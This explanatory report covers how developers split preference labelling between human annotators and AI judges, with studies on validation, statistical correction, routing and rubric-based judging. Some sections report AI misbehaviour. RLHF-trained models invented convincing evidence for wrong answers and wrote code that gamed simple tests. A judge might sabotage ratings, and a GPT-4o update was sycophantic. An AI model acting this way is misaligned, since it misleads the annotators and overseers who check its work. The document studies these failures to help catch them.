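Developers can divide the work in four main ways. The AI judge can label everything while people audit a sample, or people can label only the items they are likely to judge better than the AI. AI can give evidence or criticism to annotators who make the decision themselves, or people can write the rules that an AI judge applies. A team can combine these methods, but each depends on knowing how good the judge is.

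### How closely AI judges match experts

The fairest standard for an AI judge is how often one expert agrees with another, which in MultiPref was only about half the time. Jha's judges, all open models, came close to this low standard. They matched the experts' majority label on 43% to 47% of comparisons and leaned slightly towards the crowd workers' labels. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the judges' figures exclude every comparison on which a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

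Such reversals affected 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge. When Jha had one judge reply with a single digit instead of a short structured record, its verdicts also changed, matching the old ones on only 47% of 500 comparisons. A team should therefore validate a judge with the exact model, prompt and output format it will use. It should also run each comparison in both orders and either treat a reversal as a tie or send the comparison to a person.

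An AI judge's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets. Most of the models' scores for agreement with the combined human labels were lower than those of individual people. The models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and on some safety datasets they agreed with people less than chance would predict. Far better models have since replaced them, but the researchers' advice to validate a judge on each task still makes sense. They also warn that people and AI judges may agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

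*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a statistical framework by Calderon and colleagues for using a limited number of human labels to decide whether a model can replace annotators. A small team can run a simple test in which three experts label the same 200 comparisons. The lead calculates how often each expert agrees with the other two, then puts the AI judge in each expert's place in turn. If the judge agrees with the remaining two about as often as the expert it replaced did, it is a reasonable substitute on that kind of comparison.

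### Auditing a judge that labels everything

In this arrangement, the judge labels every comparison, and the software draws a random sample for annotators to label without seeing the judge's verdicts. The lead reads the disagreements to find out what the judge gets wrong. The team can also use the sample to correct the judge's overall result, a method called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the judge compares two checkpoints on 5,000 prompts and gives the new one a win rate of 57%. On 300 separate prompts from the same source, the judge gives it 56% and the annotators give it 52%. The judge seems to overrate the new checkpoint by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 57 − 4, or 53%.

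The uncertainty in this estimate comes from both sets of prompts:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's verdicts / 5,000 + variance of the differences / 300)

Each difference is the annotator's verdict minus the judge's, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the judge and annotators differ on 10% of the prompts, the standard error is about 1.9 points. With the 300 human labels alone, it would be 2.9 points, and the team would need about 660 labels to reach 1.9. If the judge and annotators differ on 25% of the prompts, the standard error is about 3.0 points, so using the judge is no better than using the human labels alone.

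The correction can change the decision. Even with 10% disagreement, the corrected interval runs from about 49% to 57%, so the new checkpoint may be no better than the old one. Without the correction, the judge's 57%, with a margin of error of only 1.4 points, would look like a clear win.

A team can get a little more from a poor judge by giving it less weight. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe the general form:

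estimate = annotators' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

The example above sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 would leave the judge out. With 25% disagreement, a λ of about 0.5 lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, so even this judge helps somewhat.

These corrections move the judge towards the annotators' standard, including any mistakes the annotators make. They also depend on the 300 prompts being a fair sample. If the lead picks the cases that look most interesting, the 4-point gap may not apply to the other 5,000.

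### Correcting the judge during training

Correcting a win rate leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a team that wants to train on the judge's labels needs another method. ABC-Align applies the same idea to each training step. Training calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights, and ABC-Align calculates three of them:

- **H** uses human labels on a small batch.
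- **J** uses the judge's labels on the same small batch.
- **L** uses the judge's labels on a large batch.

It then combines them:

update = a × H + b × L + (1 − a − b) × J

Setting a to 1 removes the judge's bias on average, which is what earlier prediction-powered methods did. But the small number of human labels then sets a minimum level of noise in the update, however many AI labels the team adds. A lower a reduces the noise but lets in a share of the judge's bias, equal to 1 − a. With a very large supply of AI labels, the best choice is:

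a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S/n is the minimum noise. If B² equals S/n, the best a is one half. A more biased judge or a larger human sample moves the best a towards 1. ABC-Align estimates the balance as training proceeds.

Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they simulated the AI judge by flipping existing labels at random. When they kept the original labels on 1% of the data and flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the reward model reached 77% accuracy. An earlier prediction-powered method reached 70%, and training on that 1% alone reached 64%.

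Random flips are easier to correct than a real judge's consistent preference for, say, long answers. In a smaller test with labels from real reward models, ABC-Align still did best. Strangely, it also raised accuracy from 66% to 71% with labels from an untrained model that agreed with people only half the time. Those labels should contain almost no information about preferences, so some of the method's advantage probably has another cause.

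### Sending people the items they judge best

In a random audit, annotators spend much of their time on easy cases. Routing instead uses the judge's confidence to decide which items people label. The team runs the judge several times on each item and treats the share of matching verdicts as the judge's confidence. It then measures the judge's accuracy at each confidence level on a human-labelled sample, sets a cutoff, and sends every item below it to people.

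In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. An AI rater with a search engine judged the accuracy of each sentence 50 times. Crowd workers judged the same sentences, and the researchers sent people the 280 on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less.

| Who judged | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
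|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of crowd workers | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with crowd workers on the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with crowd workers who saw the AI's evidence on the 280 | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The crowd workers were worse than the AI overall but better where it was unsure. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

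Routing helped much less in a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78%. Those items were hard to find because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. An in-house team of specialists would probably know the answer more often, but it would still need a way to find the items where it could correct the model.

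A model's confidence can be a good guide to its accuracy on one task and misleading on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) checked labels that a model gave with at least 90% confidence. These labels reached the target of 85% accuracy on only 6 of 14 tasks. Accuracy was 97.5% for figurative language but 61.1% for predicting toxicity in conversations. A team therefore has to keep auditing a random sample of the confident labels, or it will never see the mistakes among them.

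Routing can also use features of the comparison itself. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024), which introduced MultiPref, proposed using data to learn which comparisons should go to people and which to AI.

A team of five with 125 hours a week would spend 15 of them on a blind audit of 300 comparisons at 3 minutes each. The remaining 110 hours would cover 550 difficult comparisons at 12 minutes each. If 15% of comparisons need a person, as in the Google DeepMind test, the team could support a weekly batch of about 3,700, compared with 625 if it spent 12 minutes on every comparison.

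### Using human labels to guide millions of AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to find out where a reward model was weak and to show AI judges how to label similar cases. Its researchers at Skywork AI started with existing public comparisons and repeated these steps eight times:

1. **Check some labels by hand.** Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI models but could not leave the decision to them.
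2. **Train a reward model on AI labels and test it on the human ones.** This showed which kinds of comparison it got wrong.
3. **Find more of the same kind.** For each mistake, the software retrieved up to eight similar unchecked comparisons. It retrieved fewer when the reward model was right, and only one when it was right with 90% confidence.
4. **Have AI judges label them.** Each judge first saw similar comparisons with human-checked labels. The researchers combined repeated verdicts from several models.

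These rounds produced about a million comparisons. The researchers then processed tens of millions more without annotators. They used the best reward model, another trained only on human-checked labels, and the AI judges to decide which labels to keep. The final training set had 26 million comparisons.

In first-round tests, filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points to the gain from AI judges alone, at little extra cost.

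Annotators also needed support. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points with AI-written notes on the task and the qualities of a good answer, and by 3.2 points with the full procedure and tools. The best "human" labels therefore came from people working with AI. The AI judges were early-2025 models or older, so current ones might narrow the gap.

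### When wrong answers become more convincing

People can correct an AI judge only if they notice when an answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF could make wrong answers harder to notice. They applied it to small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs, and had people judge answers from before and after training.

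For the stories, 35 evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
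|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write. Training had rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

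In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code behind this study. They report that the software cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing.

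They gave both models the full story in one of the three settings and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. They did not repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

The original study is still good evidence that hurried people accept fluent wrong answers, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead them. However, a team could recreate the same flaw by asking annotators to judge long answers without the source documents or the time to read them. The annotators would then mostly reward answers that sound right.

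### AI critiques and false alarms

One remedy is to have another model point out possible errors before the annotator decides. OpenAI's CriticGPT did this for code in 2024. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also say that a critic that finds more real faults tends to report more false ones.

Suppose 40 of 200 answers contain a serious error, and annotators working alone find 20 of them. An AI critic flags 32 of the 40, but also flags 48 of the 160 sound answers. If annotators confirm every real error the critic flags and reject three quarters of its false alarms, they miss 8 errors and wrongly mark 12 sound answers as faulty. That makes 20 mistakes, the same number as when they worked alone. Checking the 48 false alarms at 3 minutes each also takes them almost two and a half hours.

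Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. It probably is for drug doses, where a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary correction. But if the labels will train a model, wrongly rejecting sound answers could teach it to avoid correct but unusual solutions. A team should therefore measure both kinds of mistake, using some answers with known faults and others with none.

### What annotators lose by seeing the verdict first

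Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may always defer to an AI assistant that gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different groups of crowd workers different parts of the AI rater's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, workers who saw its verdict and reasoning were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people with no help, so they gained little overall.

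Search results and quotations without a verdict worked better. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not measurably reduce accuracy.

As the workers gained experience, their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In this later round, the evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A trained in-house team may resemble these experienced workers more than beginners, so it should retest its tools as its annotators improve.

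Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed participants the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than catching mistakes.

Showing annotators the judge's verdicts also biases the audit, because the judge looks more accurate when it has influenced the people checking it. In the win-rate example, the judge overrated the new checkpoint by 4 points. If annotators had seen its verdicts and accepted half of those they would otherwise have rejected, the measured gap might have been 2 points, and the corrected win rate would have been 55% instead of 53%.

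In a sensible interface, annotators give their own verdict before they see the evidence or critique, and can then revise it. The team can use the first verdict to validate the judge and the revised one for training. Comparing the two also shows how often the AI's help corrected annotators and how often it misled them.

### Writing rules for a judge to apply

People can also state their standard once and have an AI judge apply it to every answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Four models each answered every question six times, with a different set of passages each time, which produced 2,400 answers. Three of the six sets left out the passage needed for the answer.

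An AI judge labelled, in separate steps, whether the model had attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. A fixed rule then compared answers on those qualities in that order, and the first difference decided the winner. If the necessary passage was missing, the rule ranked responses higher if the model declined to guess. The rule produced 1,220 clear preferences from 3,600 comparisons.

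Separate steps make the policy easy to change. A developer that decides completeness should matter more can reorder the rule and recalculate the preferences without new labels. Separate steps also let the developer see which part of the standard the judge applies badly.

Three other AI judges labelled the same answers. With their labels, the rule picked the same winner for 91.7% of the preferences and reversed only 1.2%. However, no legal expert checked the labels, and all four judges could have misunderstood the law in the same way.

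The rule also unintentionally made length a clue to which answer had won, since declining to answer usually takes fewer words than answering. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote some answers to make their lengths more similar, one model's accuracy on their test rose from 66.0% to 84.9%. People who write such rules should therefore inspect the resulting pairs as well as the individual labels.

An in-house team can check the judge against the team's own labels and reword any rule the judge misreads, as the rubric writers at Surge AI do. The team should then test the new wording on fresh answers, because it has already adjusted the wording to fit the original ones, and testing on those would make the wording look better than it is.

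### Which judgments people keep

Developers publish little about how they divide rating work between people and AI judges. Jain and colleagues write that people still help train and evaluate Google DeepMind's AI judges. They give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become better overall. A model in training may learn to exploit weaknesses in an AI judge that people may not share. Human values change, and an AI judge's predictions of what people will want in a completely new situation are uncertain. A very capable AI judge might also deliberately sabotage the ratings.

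These reasons don't justify giving people every important decision. The crowd workers in the Google DeepMind test were less accurate than the AI on most factual sentences, so having them judge all of those sentences would have made the results worse. People are most useful for setting the policy, labelling the items used to test the AI judge, and deciding cases unlike any the judge has seen. They also remain responsible for release decisions. After its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give testers' impressions more weight in these decisions.
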